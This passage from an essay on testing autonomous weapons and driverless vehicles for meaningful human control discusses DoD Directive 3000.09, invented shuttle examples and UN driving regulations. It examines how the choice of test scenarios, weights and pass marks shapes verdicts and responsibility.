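*Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (US Department of Defense, Directive 3000.09, 2023), the main American rule on the subject, requires testing that gives "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as expected in "realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". The earlier version referred to ensuring this. Scharre (2023), of the Center for a New American Security, calls the new wording a softer requirement. It is softer, but it's also more accurate,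 because nobody can ensure that a weapon will work as expected across an unlimited range of conditions. Deciding how much confidence is sufficient is harder, and the directive gives no figure. It states only that the standard of testing should match the possible consequences of an attack on the wrong target.

Under the directive's phrase "realistic and practicable", the test should include anything an enemy could actually do and may leave out the rest. The directive doesn't define either word, so the testers have to judge what the enemy is capable of, and a clever enemy will try to do more than they estimated.

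The directive also accepts stopping or asking as a correct response. If a weapon can't complete its attack within the time, area and other limits that the commander intended, it must break off or get further input from an operator before continuing. The glossary defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to an acceptable level while still carrying out the mission, and not as "never engaging targets", so a weapon that always holds back doesn't meet the definition. The San Francisco case suggests a further check. If the same jamming signal leaves 200 drones unable to navigate, they will all ask for an operator at once, over a radio link that the jamming may have cut. Testers should examine breaking off most closely in that scenario, because it doesn't need an operator.

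Several provisions concern changes that appear only after testing. Before the department puts an autonomous weapon into use, senior officials must check that somebody will monitor changes in its surroundings, data inputs and use that could lead to failures, and that engineers can reprogram it quickly. If the intended surroundings or expected countermeasures differ substantially from those the approval covered, the weapon needs a new review. Some defensive systems that operators supervise are exempt from these reviews, and the deputy secretary can waive them for urgent military need, but the testing requirements apply to every autonomous weapon the directive covers.

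These rules may no longer be in force as written. On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the directive within 90 days (by 3 September) and a review every year after that. A week later the Democratic senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defence secretary to ask what would protect soldiers and civilians if the update shortened testing. Gallego (2026) worries that an enemy could manipulate hastily fielded weapons into killing allied civilians in order to make the host country close its bases to American forces. He also quotes the memorandum's aim of adapting commercial and open-source AI for military use. Using such models makes distribution shift more likely, because they learned mostly from civilian data, and the officers who test them may not be able to find out which data.

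If testing gets shorter, monitoring in the field has to catch more. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Officials from three of them didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The sample is small, some of the projects were at an early stage, and the auditors were checking them against a 2021 memo on responsible AI, not the directive. Still, without monitoring, an attack on the wrong people may be the first sign that the battlefield no longer resembles the data.

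## How far can the verdict on one system change with the range?

This example uses two invented shuttle services, P and Q, with invented figures. In each, a vehicle drives itself while a remote supervisor from the operating company watches through its cameras and can stop it. P's software is excellent on its usual streets but leaves anything odd to the supervisor. Q's software makes a few more mistakes on an ordinary day, but it brakes by itself if the supervisor doesn't answer.

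Each service meets 10,000 occasions a year on which a pedestrian gives it sufficient reason to stop. A tester measures closeness from the actual case, in which somebody steps off the kerb on a dry afternoon. The misuse is giving a supervisor more vehicles to watch than the maker's instructions allow.

| Kind of occasion | Number | P stops | Q stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the actual one | 8,000 | 7,992 (99.9%) | 7,960 (99.5%) |
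| Elsewhere in the design conditions | 1,900 | 1,862 (98%) | 1,881 (99%) |
| Foreseeable misuse | 90 | 45 (50%) | 81 (90%) |
| Unlike the training data | 10 | 1 (10%) | 6 (60%) |

### Adding one kind of occasion at a time

Suppose a service passes if it stops on at least 99.2% of the occasions in the range. A tester who widens the range step by step and counts every occasion once gets these results:

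| Range | P | Q | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close occasions only | 99.90% | 99.50% | Both |
| All design conditions | 99.54% | 99.40% | Both |
| Design conditions and misuse | 99.09% | 99.32% | Only Q |
| All 10,000 occasions | 99.00% | 99.28% | Only Q |

On the close occasions, P misses 8 stops and Q misses 40. Elsewhere in the design conditions, P misses 38 and Q misses 19, which cuts P's lead from 32 stops to 13. Including misuse adds 45 misses for P and 9 for Q, which puts Q ahead by 23. P also now fails, because its misses rise from 46 to 91 and the pass mark still allows only 79. The 90 extra occasions are too few to raise that limit by one stop.

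The last step makes little difference. P misses nine of the ten stops in unfamiliar conditions, but its score falls by only 0.09 percentage points because the tester weights each kind of occasion by how often it occurs. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) calls this frequency "exposure", the expected number of such scenarios a vehicle meets per unit of time, and proposes estimating it from driving data. The method suits a town that wants to know how many missed stops to expect in a year, which would be 100 from P and 72 from Q.

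Q leads overall only because of the 90 misuse occasions. Without them, P would miss 55 stops and Q 63. Q stays ahead if any other kind of occasion is left out. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), which scores AI models on how they affect people, reports a similar case. The model Terra had a small lead over Luna on the positive measures, but leaving out either of two component tests reversed it. Terra kept its lead on the negative measures whichever test was left out.

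### Giving each kind of occasion the same weight

A tester may care less about the yearly total than about whether a service can cope with each kind of situation. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes a library of test scenarios with no weights for how often they occur, because the aim is to cover the skills a car needs and not to estimate its crash rate. One simple way to ignore frequency is to average the percentages for the different kinds of occasion:

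| Range | P | Q | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close occasions only | 99.90% | 99.50% | Both |
| All design conditions | 98.95% | 99.25% | Only Q |
| Design conditions and misuse | 82.63% | 96.17% | Neither |
| All 10,000 occasions | 64.48% | 87.13% | Neither |

If every kind of occasion has the same weight, P fails as soon as the range covers all the design conditions, because its 98% on 1,900 occasions counts as much as its 99.9% on 8,000. When the tester adds misuse, it makes up a third of the score despite being less than 1% of the occasions, which is enough to make Q fail too. In the widest range, each of the ten unfamiliar occasions counts as much as 800 close ones. P's score falls by 35.4 points between the narrowest range and the widest, compared with 0.9 points if the tester counts every occasion once.

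Even with equal weights, the verdict can depend on how the tester divides up the occasions. Suppose the tester splits the close occasions into afternoon and evening, and P stops on 99.9% of each. Its average over the design conditions becomes (99.9 + 99.9 + 98) / 3 = 99.27%, and it passes, although it drives as before.

In *BenchScope*, Sha and Zhao (2026) found the same weakness in the Open LLM Leaderboard v2, which ranked language models by their average score on six tests. Two of the tests ordered the models almost identically (a correlation of 0.96), so the average counted much the same ability twice. When Sha and Zhao weighted the tests at random, the top model changed 38% of the time. The model that led under equal weights ranked 441st out of 4,576 in mathematics.

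### Moving the pass mark

Nothing in the example justifies 99.2%, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave the threshold to be set for each purpose. If every occasion counts once, other marks give these results:

| Pass mark | Ranges P passes | Ranges Q passes |
|---|---|---|
| 99.0% | All four | All four |
| 99.2% | The two narrowest | All four |
| 99.45% | The two narrowest | Only the narrowest |
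| 99.6% | Only the narrowest | None |

A strict mark favours P, even though Q misses fewer stops overall, because P reaches 99.6% on the close occasions and Q does not reach it in any range. A moderate mark favours Q. A tester who had already seen the figures could therefore favour either service by choosing the mark, without changing the range or the weights.

A tester also can't set a pass mark before choosing the range of situations. Vetter, in *On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?*, discusses a proposal by the philosophers David Manley and Ryan Wasserman that a thing has a disposition if it would respond in the relevant way in a "suitable proportion" of cases. She asks what the proportion is supposed to be suitable for. A glass is equally fragile whichever cases we count, but it might break in 70% of the cases in which somebody drops it and in fewer than 1% of all situations,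 since in most of them it is in a cupboard.

A shuttle's score can change in the same way. Suppose a tester adds a million moments when nobody is in the way and the right response is to drive on. If P gets all of them right, its score rises from 99.00% to 99.99%, although it still misses 100 stops a year.

*Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) limits how often each type of scenario may lead to harm of a given severity, rather than using a single average. If the limit were 40 missed stops a year for each kind of occasion, Q would narrowly pass in every range, and P would fail once the range included misuse. If the limit were 30, Q would fail even on the close occasions, while P would pass on those but fail in the rest of the design conditions. Neither limit could reveal a fault in unfamiliar conditions, because only ten such occasions arise in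 a year.

A rule that required only one right response, as the weak grade of responsiveness does, would pass both services in every range, because the close occasions already contain thousands of right responses and widening the range can't remove them. Both services would fail in every range if every response had to be right.

### Who answers for a missed stop?

Suppose one of P's shuttles hits a pedestrian while its supervisor is watching twelve vehicles, although the maker's instructions allow only four. If the range covers only the design conditions and every occasion counts once, P passes. That verdict implies that the service responds to pedestrians well enough when people use it as intended, so the accident looks like a lapse by someone who used it wrongly. The company can then blame the supervisor, who had a camera picture and a stop button.

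If the range includes foreseeable misuse, P fails, even though the accident is the same. The service lacks meaningful human control with the staffing the company actually used, and having a button is a poor reason to blame the supervisor, since nobody can watch twelve streets at once. The question of blame shifts to the manager who assigned the vehicles, and perhaps to the maker, which could have expected some companies to save on staff and could have designed the shuttle to brake when nobody answers.

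Equal weights produce a different failure. P fails over the design conditions because it misses 1 stop in 50 outside the most common situations. If a missed stop injures a pedestrian while the supervisor is watching only four vehicles, the company and the supervisor have followed the instructions. The maker is accountable for selling the shuttle for conditions it handles badly, unless it disclosed the miss rate and the company accepted it.

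Passing the test doesn't excuse anyone either, because whoever knowingly puts a service on the road is responsible for its missed stops, which happen on 1 in 1,000 close occasions for P and 1 in 200 for Q. A town that tested only close occasions would approve both services and could reasonably choose P, but it would then have no warning about the overloaded supervisors.

Failing the test also doesn't mean that nobody is responsible. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven insist that tracing requires people along the chain who are able and motivated to prevent the harm, not just somebody to blame after an accident. People at the company could prevent harm from misuse, because any of them can count the vehicles on a supervisor's screen, but there may be nobody who could prevent harm in conditions unlike the training data. If no one could have known that P would miss nine of those ten stops, the tracing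 condition fails and a responsibility gap opens. Q's better record doesn't rule out a gap for the four stops it misses, because that also depends on what its people could have known.

### Driving systems that change places

The ranking of real systems can also change when the range widens. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) tested seven driving models that learn from data on 100 pairs of routes in CARLA, a widely used simulator. Both routes in a pair had the same location and traffic, but one contained something new, such as an animal crossing the road where there would normally be a pedestrian. The table shows how often three of the models completed the routes successfully.

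| Model | Familiar routes | Changed routes |
|---|---|---|
| PlanT 2.0 | 85.0% | 58.0% |
| SimLingo | 79.3% | 55.0% |
| TransFuser++ | 78.5% | 61.1% |

TransFuser++ is the worst of the three on familiar routes and the best on changed ones. In a mixed test, it would beat SimLingo if more than about 12% of the routes were changed, but PlanT 2.0 only if more than about 68% were. PlanT 2.0 also has an advantage no real car has, because it gets the exact position of everything from the simulator. Gerstenecker and colleagues don't claim that their results carry over to real roads.

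Some of the failures would be hard to find by checking only what a system perceives. On one route with a blocked road, TransFuser++ correctly detected a vehicle in its way but still planned to drive at full speed, so it was receptive to the reason without reacting to it.

A single system's score can also fall much further than P's did when every occasion counted once. *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2025) compares planners, the part of the software that chooses a car's path, on two sets of scenarios. PDM-Closed, which mostly follows its lane, scores about 92 out of 100 on a set of common situations and about 42 on a set of rare and crowded ones. The common set consists mainly of situations that basic lane-following can handle. The fall is so large because the rare situations are scored separately, with no easy ones to raise the average.

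### Where the example is too tidy

In the example, every occasion belongs to exactly one kind. In practice the kinds overlap, as when a supervisor with too many vehicles is also watching a snowstorm, and people can disagree about where one kind ends and another begins. If a tester decides that a fifth vehicle is still ordinary use, 30 of the 90 misuse occasions move into the design conditions, along with 15 of P's misses and 3 of Q's. P's lead over Q in the design conditions then shrinks from 13 stops to one.

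The example also assumes that the tester knows the rates. *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020) explains that nobody can run every scenario of a given kind, so a tester can make only statistical claims about them all. If the ten unfamiliar occasions were a random sample, a 95% confidence interval for P's true rate would run from below 1% to about 45%, and for Q's from about 26% to 88%. The gap between their equally weighted scores in the widest range could be as small as 6 points or as large as 32. P's lead in the design conditions would also be uncertain, because two equally good services would differ by 13 or more stops about one time in five.

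Small experiments can't distinguish between systems as good as P and Q. In *CARE-Drive*, Suryana and colleagues ran each condition 30 times, which was enough to reveal large effects, such as the effect of explanation length. But a system that is right only 90% of the time would get all 30 right about 4% of the time. Even on 1,000 close occasions, P would miss only about one stop and Q about five.

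A percentage also counts all missed stops equally, whether the shuttle brushes somebody's coat or kills them. *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* accepts a simple success rate for comfort functions but doubts that it suits safety goals. And because all 10,000 occasions call for a stop, a shuttle that never left the depot would score 100%. Gerstenecker and colleagues guard against this by including routes where the vehicle should keep driving, for example past a traffic cone in the next lane. A fuller comparison of P and Q would also need occasions of that kind, and Q might do worse on them because it brakes whenever its supervisor doesn't answer.

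## Is there a principle for choosing the range?

In the shuttle example, a town could get the verdict it wanted by choosing the range of situations. To prevent that, a tester needs a reason, independent of who will pass, for including some situations and leaving out others. The simplest proposal is to derive the range from the purpose of the test.

### What is the test for?

Situations close to the actual one suit an investigator of a single accident, while the design conditions and foreseeable misuse matter more to an official deciding on a permit. An engineer looking for faults before the product goes on sale learns most from situations in which the system is likely to fail, including conditions unlike the training data.

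These people can reach different verdicts without disagreeing. Suppose a driverless taxi hits a man in a carnival costume. The investigator finds that the taxi would have stopped if the man had been wearing a coat. The official's records show that it stops for 99.9% of pedestrians, and the engineer's tests show that it fails to detect most costumes. All three can be right, because each considered a different range of situations.

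However, they can't each reach their own verdict on meaningful human control, because that verdict bears on whether it is fair to blame the head of engineering for this accident, and the answer can't be yes for the investigator and no for the official. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also wanted a single account for all these uses. They wrote their conditions as design requirements because they think ethics should shape a technology while it can still make a difference, and they wanted the same conditions to explain afterwards who is responsible.

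One way to keep a single account is to attach a range to every verdict. The official would then certify that the taxi is under control "for pedestrians in ordinary clothes on these streets", and everyone could see that nobody had checked pedestrians in costumes. This is more honest than issuing an unqualified certificate, but it doesn't settle whether costumes should have been in the range. Different purposes can explain away a disagreement when people are asking different questions, but two officials with exactly the same purpose could still disagree about whether to include costumes.

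A maker may also run a test for one purpose and later include the result in a permit application. If the engineers were looking for failures, the score will make the car look worse than it is, and if they were checking routine scenes after a software update, it will make the car look better. An official who receives a score should therefore ask why the maker ran the test.

### What a careful driver could have avoided

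*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) already gives one principle legal force. It covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car within its lane at up to 130 km/h and may operate only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic. Such a system "shall not cause any collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable". A tester can therefore leave out collisions that nobody could reasonably have foreseen or that nobody could have prevented.

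To decide what is preventable, the regulation compares the system with a "competent and careful" human driver. It does this for three events: another vehicle cuts in, the vehicle ahead swerves away to reveal a slower one, or the vehicle ahead brakes hard. An annex gives two mathematical models of the driver. Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, describe how they work. The simpler one, often called the Japanese driver model, responds to a vehicle cutting in as follows:

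| Step | Value in the model |
|---|---|
| Sideways movement the driver ignores | Up to 0.375 m from the centre of the other lane |
| Time to perceive the risk | 0.4 s |
| Further delay before braking | 0.75 s |
| Condition for braking | Less than 2 s to a collision |
| Braking | 7.6 m/s², reached after 0.6 s |

Suppose the automated car is travelling at 100 km/h when another car starts to cut in at 70 km/h. The gap between them closes at 8.3 metres per second. With the model driver, the gap shrinks by 9.6 metres before braking starts, 4.5 metres while the brakes reach full force and 2.4 metres while the car slows to the other car's speed, about 16.5 metres in total. If the gap was 17 metres when the other car moved out of its 0.375-metre zone, the collision counts as preventable and a system that hits the car fails, whereas a collision from 16 metres counts as unpreventable.

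One principle is to test the system in situations where a careful person could have avoided harm. The maker can't change which situations those are, which gives this principle a clear advantage over a test that stops at the design conditions. It also fits ordinary ideas about responsibility, since we don't usually blame a driver for a crash that no careful driver could have prevented.

But a computer that reacted in 0.3 seconds and had the same brakes would need a gap of only about 9.5 metres, so between 9.5 and 16.5 metres it could avoid a crash that the model driver couldn't. The United Nations regulation also requires a system to avoid any collision that it can safely avoid without causing another. This seems to cover these cases, but a tester can't use the driver models to find them. According to *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025),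 the regulation allows for some remaining risk and for a system preventing only some of the collisions that a competent driver couldn't.

Avoiding collisions is also only part of careful driving. In *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving*, Reddy, Nassif and colleagues (2024) object that simulated tests concentrate on collisions and don't assess driving behaviour as a whole. This is a serious gap for a test of reasons-responsiveness. A car that follows a cyclist closely for a minute may never come near a collision, but the cyclist's discomfort is still a reason to drop back.

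### How careful is the model driver?

Olleja and colleagues tested both models on 38 real near-crashes in which a vehicle cut in. The recordings came from a large American study that had put cameras and sensors in the cars of more than 3,000 volunteers. The team reconstructed each event, removed the driver's evasive braking and let each model drive instead. In 24 of the events, the cars would have collided if nobody had reacted.

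| | Japanese model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Events in which it braked | 34 | 38 |
| Typical timing compared with the real driver (median) | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |
| Crashes | 3 | 0 |

The real drivers avoided crashing in all three events in which the Japanese model crashed. The selection of events explains little of this, because only 3 of the 685 events from which the team drew its sample were crashes. The team also left out events in which distraction contributed, but it still thinks the drivers were about average or a little less safe. If so, a competent and careful driver should have reacted sooner than these drivers did.

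The Japanese model reacts late because its delay is the same however quickly the other car moves sideways. If a 1.8-metre-wide car drifts from the middle of a 3.5-metre lane at 0.5 metres per second, it is 10 centimetres over the line when the model can first brake. At 1.5 metres per second, it is 1.25 metres over. In all three crashes, the other car was moving sideways relatively fast.

The second model predicts both cars' paths and brakes in proportion to the danger, but it seems to be too cautious. In five events it braked more than two seconds before the real driver, and once it reacted to a car two lanes away. It may therefore avoid crashes that no human driver would have avoided, which would make the standard stricter than the regulation intends. The regulation bases the conditions on "two possible performance models", so whether a cut-in counts as preventable can depend on which model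 is used.

"Reasonably foreseeable" needs a limit too. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* proposes two ways to derive it from driving data, but leaves open how rare a situation must be before testers can ignore it. According to *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), the limits vary with how much risk people accept and how often vehicles meet the situation. If a tester includes 99% of the recorded values for each of the gap, the difference in speed and the sideways speed, and the three vary independently, about one cut-in in 34 will fall outside the range. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) finds that the results also depend on how a tester describes the three events in numbers, and that the size of this effect depends on the driver model and the pass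 criteria.

### Machines fail where people don't

A more basic objection is that the human standard leads testers to situations that are hard for people, such as short gaps and sudden braking, but machines can fail in situations that people find easy. In the fatal Tesla crash of 2016, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe it, the car mistook a large white lorry for a piece of the sky. An attentive driver would hardly make that mistake, so a list of difficult situations for drivers would not have included this one.

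Strictly speaking, the principle covers this crash. Lorries crossing roads are foreseeable, and the collision was preventable because a careful driver would have seen the lorry and braked. The fault is in how testers apply the principle. The regulation's driver models take the vehicles' positions and speeds as given, so they describe a driver who never fails to see anything. If the simulation also gives the automated system exact positions, nobody tests whether the system can detect a white lorry against a bright sky.

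The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association's *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework Ver4.0* partly answers this objection. It treats perception disturbances, which interfere with what the sensors detect, separately from traffic disturbances, which come from the behaviour of other road users. But engineers have to compile the list of perception disturbances from what they know about cameras, radar and trained software, not from studying human drivers. The human standard only specifies how the car should respond once they have found a situation.

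The global rules of June 2026 for fully autonomous vehicles keep the human comparison. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a system must perform at least as well as a competent human driver. These systems will also drive on ordinary streets, where a person can appear in far more forms than a car cutting in on a motorway. A system could match a human driver on average across all those situations and still never detect a certain kind of person.

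### Weighting by likelihood and severity

A tester can include every situation and give some more weight than others, instead of drawing a boundary. Engineers commonly define risk as a combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be, a definition that Zhang and colleagues take from the safety standard ISO 26262. The table shows how likelihood and severity each affect the weight of three invented situations. Harm, in arbitrary units, is what results if the vehicle responds wrongly.

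| Situation | Times a year | Harm | Weight by likelihood | Weight by severity | Weight by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The car ahead stops in a slow queue | 10,000 | 1 | 99% | 0.0001% | 8.3% |
| A pedestrian steps out | 100 | 1,000 | 1% | 0.1% | 83.3% |
| A petrol tanker lies across a tunnel | 0.01 | 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 99.9% | 8.3% |

A vehicle that always fails in the tunnel and gets everything else right would score 99.9999% if situations are weighted by likelihood, 0.1% if they are weighted by severity, and 91.7% if they are weighted by both. Likelihood alone gives the tanker almost no weight, and severity alone does the same to the pedestrians.

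If we multiply the two as a compromise, the tanker's weight depends on a rate that nobody can measure. The table uses a rate of one such event in a hundred years, which gives the tanker 8.3% of the weight. At one event in ten years it would get 48%, and at one in a thousand years it would get 0.9%. Records don't help much. Ten years without a tanker in the tunnel would still be compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a rate as high as 0.3 a year, which would give the tanker 73% of the weight.

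Multiplication also lets common small harms offset rare grave ones. In the table, a year of bumps in queues counts the same as the tanker. That may be a reasonable way to divide a testing budget, but it is a poor way to judge control. The tanker gives a far stronger reason to stop than a slow queue does, and a system that responds to weak reasons but not to the strongest ones tracks reasons badly, even if those rarely come up.

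A tester could use severity to decide which situations to include and likelihood to decide how many variations of each to run, with a minimum number for every grave situation. The tanker would then stay in the test, even if it got only a few runs. This approach still needs a lower limit on likelihood, because otherwise any catastrophe people can imagine would qualify, including a meteorite strike. The limit can be very low, and the tester doesn't have to know exactly how often a situation occurs to apply it.

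### What people count as normal

Another approach comes from work on causation. A gardener who is supposed to water some flowers doesn't, and they die. They would have lived if either the gardener or the Queen of England had watered them, yet people say that the gardener's failure, not the Queen's, killed them. Joseph Halpern and Christopher Hitchcock, in *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2015), explain this with a ranking of possible situations by how normal they are. An alternative counts in judging a cause only if it is at least as normal as what actually happened. Watering the flowers would have been more normal than not watering them for the gardener, but less normal for the Queen.

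The rule gives a plausible answer about control after some accidents. If a remote supervisor was watching twelve vehicles when the instructions allow only four, a scenario with four vehicles is more normal than the actual one and belongs in the range. A scenario in which a passing police officer happens to stop the shuttle is less normal, so the rule excludes it.

But Halpern and Hitchcock use "normal" to cover what usually happens, what morality, laws or rules prescribe, and how things are supposed to function. In a company where everybody watches twelve vehicles, watching twelve is normal in the first sense but abnormal in the second. They also require only a partial ranking, so some situations may be neither more nor less normal than each other. That is reasonable for a theory of causal judgement, but it doesn't help a tester choose between the two scenarios.

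The rule also works badly for finding dangers in advance. An official considering a permit has no actual event to compare the alternatives with, and leaving out abnormal situations would exclude many in which machines fail. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven tell a story about the Falklands War in which the British Goalkeeper system classified an incoming Exocet missile as friendly because it was of a French type, although Argentina had fired it. The story is doubtful, since the Royal Navy fitted Goalkeeper only after that war, but it is still a useful example. A tester who included only normal situations would have assumed that missiles of an ally's type come from the ally, and would have missed the fault.

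### Moral judgement can change which alternatives seem relevant

There is also evidence that people's sense of which alternatives matter depends on what they already think of the person involved. Phillips, Luguri and Knobe (2015), in *Unifying Morality's Influence on Non-Moral Judgments*, ran nine studies on this, using pairs of stories from earlier experiments in which one version was morally worse than the other. In one pair, a captain must lighten his ship to keep it afloat in a storm. He throws cargo overboard in one version and his wife in the other. Earlier experiments had found that people are more inclined to say the captain was forced to act when he throws out the cargo, although the storm is the same.

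Phillips and his colleagues suspected that people who read the worse version pay more attention to what else the captain could have done. So in four of the studies, they asked participants to make a judgement about the story and to say how relevant the alternatives were. The judgement was different in each study: whether somebody acted freely, what caused an outcome, whether somebody did a thing or merely allowed it, and whether they acted intentionally. In all four, the moral difference between the versions affected how relevant the alternatives seemed, and this perceived relevance statistically accounted for at least part of the moral difference's effect on the other judgement.

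Such a pattern could also arise if the participants' answers to one question influenced their answers to the other. In four further studies, the experimenters therefore varied the relevance of the alternatives instead of just measuring it, and the judgements changed too. The ninth study found that thinking of an alternative affects people's judgements only if they regard it as relevant.

This could bias a test of control. Two investigators might examine the same crash. One already thinks the company behaved recklessly, so alternatives in which it hired more supervisors or fitted a second sensor seem obviously relevant to her. The other thinks well of the company and finds those alternatives far-fetched. Each builds a range, and the results support what each of them thought at the start. Their views about blame have then influenced the verdict on control, which is supposed to help decide whether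 blame is fair.

The experiments involved people reading short stories, not professionals designing tests, so the effect may be weaker among testers with rules to follow. Some moral influence is also legitimate. A duty to limit each supervisor to four vehicles is a reason to ask what would have happened with four. A general opinion of the company gives no such reason, and the danger is that it will affect the choice of range anyway. It would partly help if the person choosing the range didn't know which company was involved or how badly the accident ended. The ninth study suggests that giving both investigators the same long list of alternatives wouldn't be enough, because they could still dismiss different items as irrelevant.

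### Can a theory of control or ability supply the rule?

Some philosophers define control and ability in terms of success across a range of circumstances. In *The Shape of Agency* (2021), Joshua Shepherd explains an agent's control by how reliably its behaviour would match its plan across a sufficiently large and well-selected set of circumstances. A lucky success isn't enough, because the agent must be able to repeat it when the circumstances change. Romy Jaster, in *Agents' Abilities* (2020), proposes that a person is able to do something if she does it in a sufficient proportion of the relevant possible situations in which she intends to.

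On a view like Jaster's, moments in which nobody is in the way don't bear on a shuttle's ability to stop for people, just as the hours a pianist spends asleep don't count against her ability to play. A tester therefore couldn't raise the shuttle's score by adding such moments. For a machine, the equivalent of Jaster's reference to intention is to count only situations that contain a reason for the response in question. This settles what the score should be a percentage of, but not which of the countless situations with a pedestrian to include.

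Shepherd's reference to a plan gives a little more guidance. If a town plans to run a shuttle all year, the circumstances surely include winter, even if the maker has tested only in summer. The range would then follow from what people have undertaken to do. But nobody plans to overload a supervisor, so the range would leave out misuse unless the tester added it for some other reason. A company could also keep its plans vague or modest, which would give it much the same control over the test as writing its own design conditions.

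Neither definition specifies which circumstances are "well selected" or "relevant". Jaster holds that context determines both which situations are relevant and what proportion is sufficient. This is plausible as an account of how people talk. A swimming teacher and a lifeguard can mean different things when they say that a child can swim, because one is thinking of a pool and the other of the sea. But when a maker and a pedestrian disagree about whether a car can stop for people, they share a context and want different things from the car. These theories explain why a verdict on control needs a range of situations, but they leave the choice of range open.

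### Who should decide?

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven expected something like this. They describe meaningful human control as "context- and norm-dependent" and accept that people who agree on the tracking condition may still disagree about whether a system meets it, because their norms differ. They don't say who should settle such disagreements, but their example of automated driving gives a hint. They would require a car to follow the traffic rules that society sets through a public authority, and some unwritten conventions that reflect road users' interests, but possibly not an individual driver's peculiar reading of the rules.

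The developer knows most about the system. Its engineers have seen the training data and the failures that never reached the public, so they can suggest situations that no outsider would think of. But the developer also gains from a narrow range, so it shouldn't make the final decision about which situations to leave out.

A regulator has less to gain from a particular verdict and can hold all makers to the same range, but it has less information and limited time. *Driving scenarios for safety demonstration of automated systems*, which discusses the French approach, describes how the number of manageable situations limits the choice, even in simulation. A regulator may also rely on industry for its standards. Olleja and colleagues report that the regulation gives no reasons for the numbers in the Japanese driver model, and they refer readers to the Japanese carmakers' association for some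 of the background. The lack of explanation gave people outside the industry little chance to question a model that turned out to crash where ordinary drivers didn't, though it doesn't show that the carmakers chose lenient numbers.

The people at risk have the strongest claim to be heard, because many of them never agreed to take the risk. A shuttle can injure a pedestrian who has never ridden in one. Local people also know things that a national regulator doesn't, such as where children climb through a fence or which junction floods. They usually can't judge how the software works, and a recent accident in the news may lead them to ask for more tests of one danger than it deserves. They also disagree. A blind man may want the shuttle to stop whenever he is near the kerb, while a passenger who is late for work may not.

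These groups don't need equal power over the decision. One arrangement would let all of them add situations but let only the regulator remove one, and require it to publish its reasons. The developer could then contribute what it knows but couldn't remove a situation that exposes a weakness, and residents could add the hole in the fence without having to understand the software. The regulator would still have to remove situations quite often to keep the list short enough to test. Because its reasons would be published, people could challenge specific claims, such as that a junction floods too rarely to matter.

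When vehicles are sold across borders, the people at risk may live far from whoever chooses the range of test situations. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, an agency report from June 2026, describes a UN forum of governments, carmakers and technology companies. Countries that apply the new rules under a 1958 agreement will accept vehicles from each other without further controls. If an authority in one country chooses too narrow a range, pedestrians in another will face the risk, and they can't vote that authority's government out. This is a reason to publish the choice of situations as well as the pass or fail result.

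The arrangement fails almost completely for weapons. A defence ministry may commission the weapon, set the standard for testing it and give the order to use it. Civilians in the place where it will operate have the most to lose. They often live under a hostile government, and the ministry can't consult them about an attack it has to keep secret. Humanitarian organisations and lawyers can represent their interests while the ministry is still designing the tests, when there is no particular attack to conceal. They could insist, for example, that the tests include families fleeing along the same road as soldiers, or a farmer carrying a tool that looks like a rifle.
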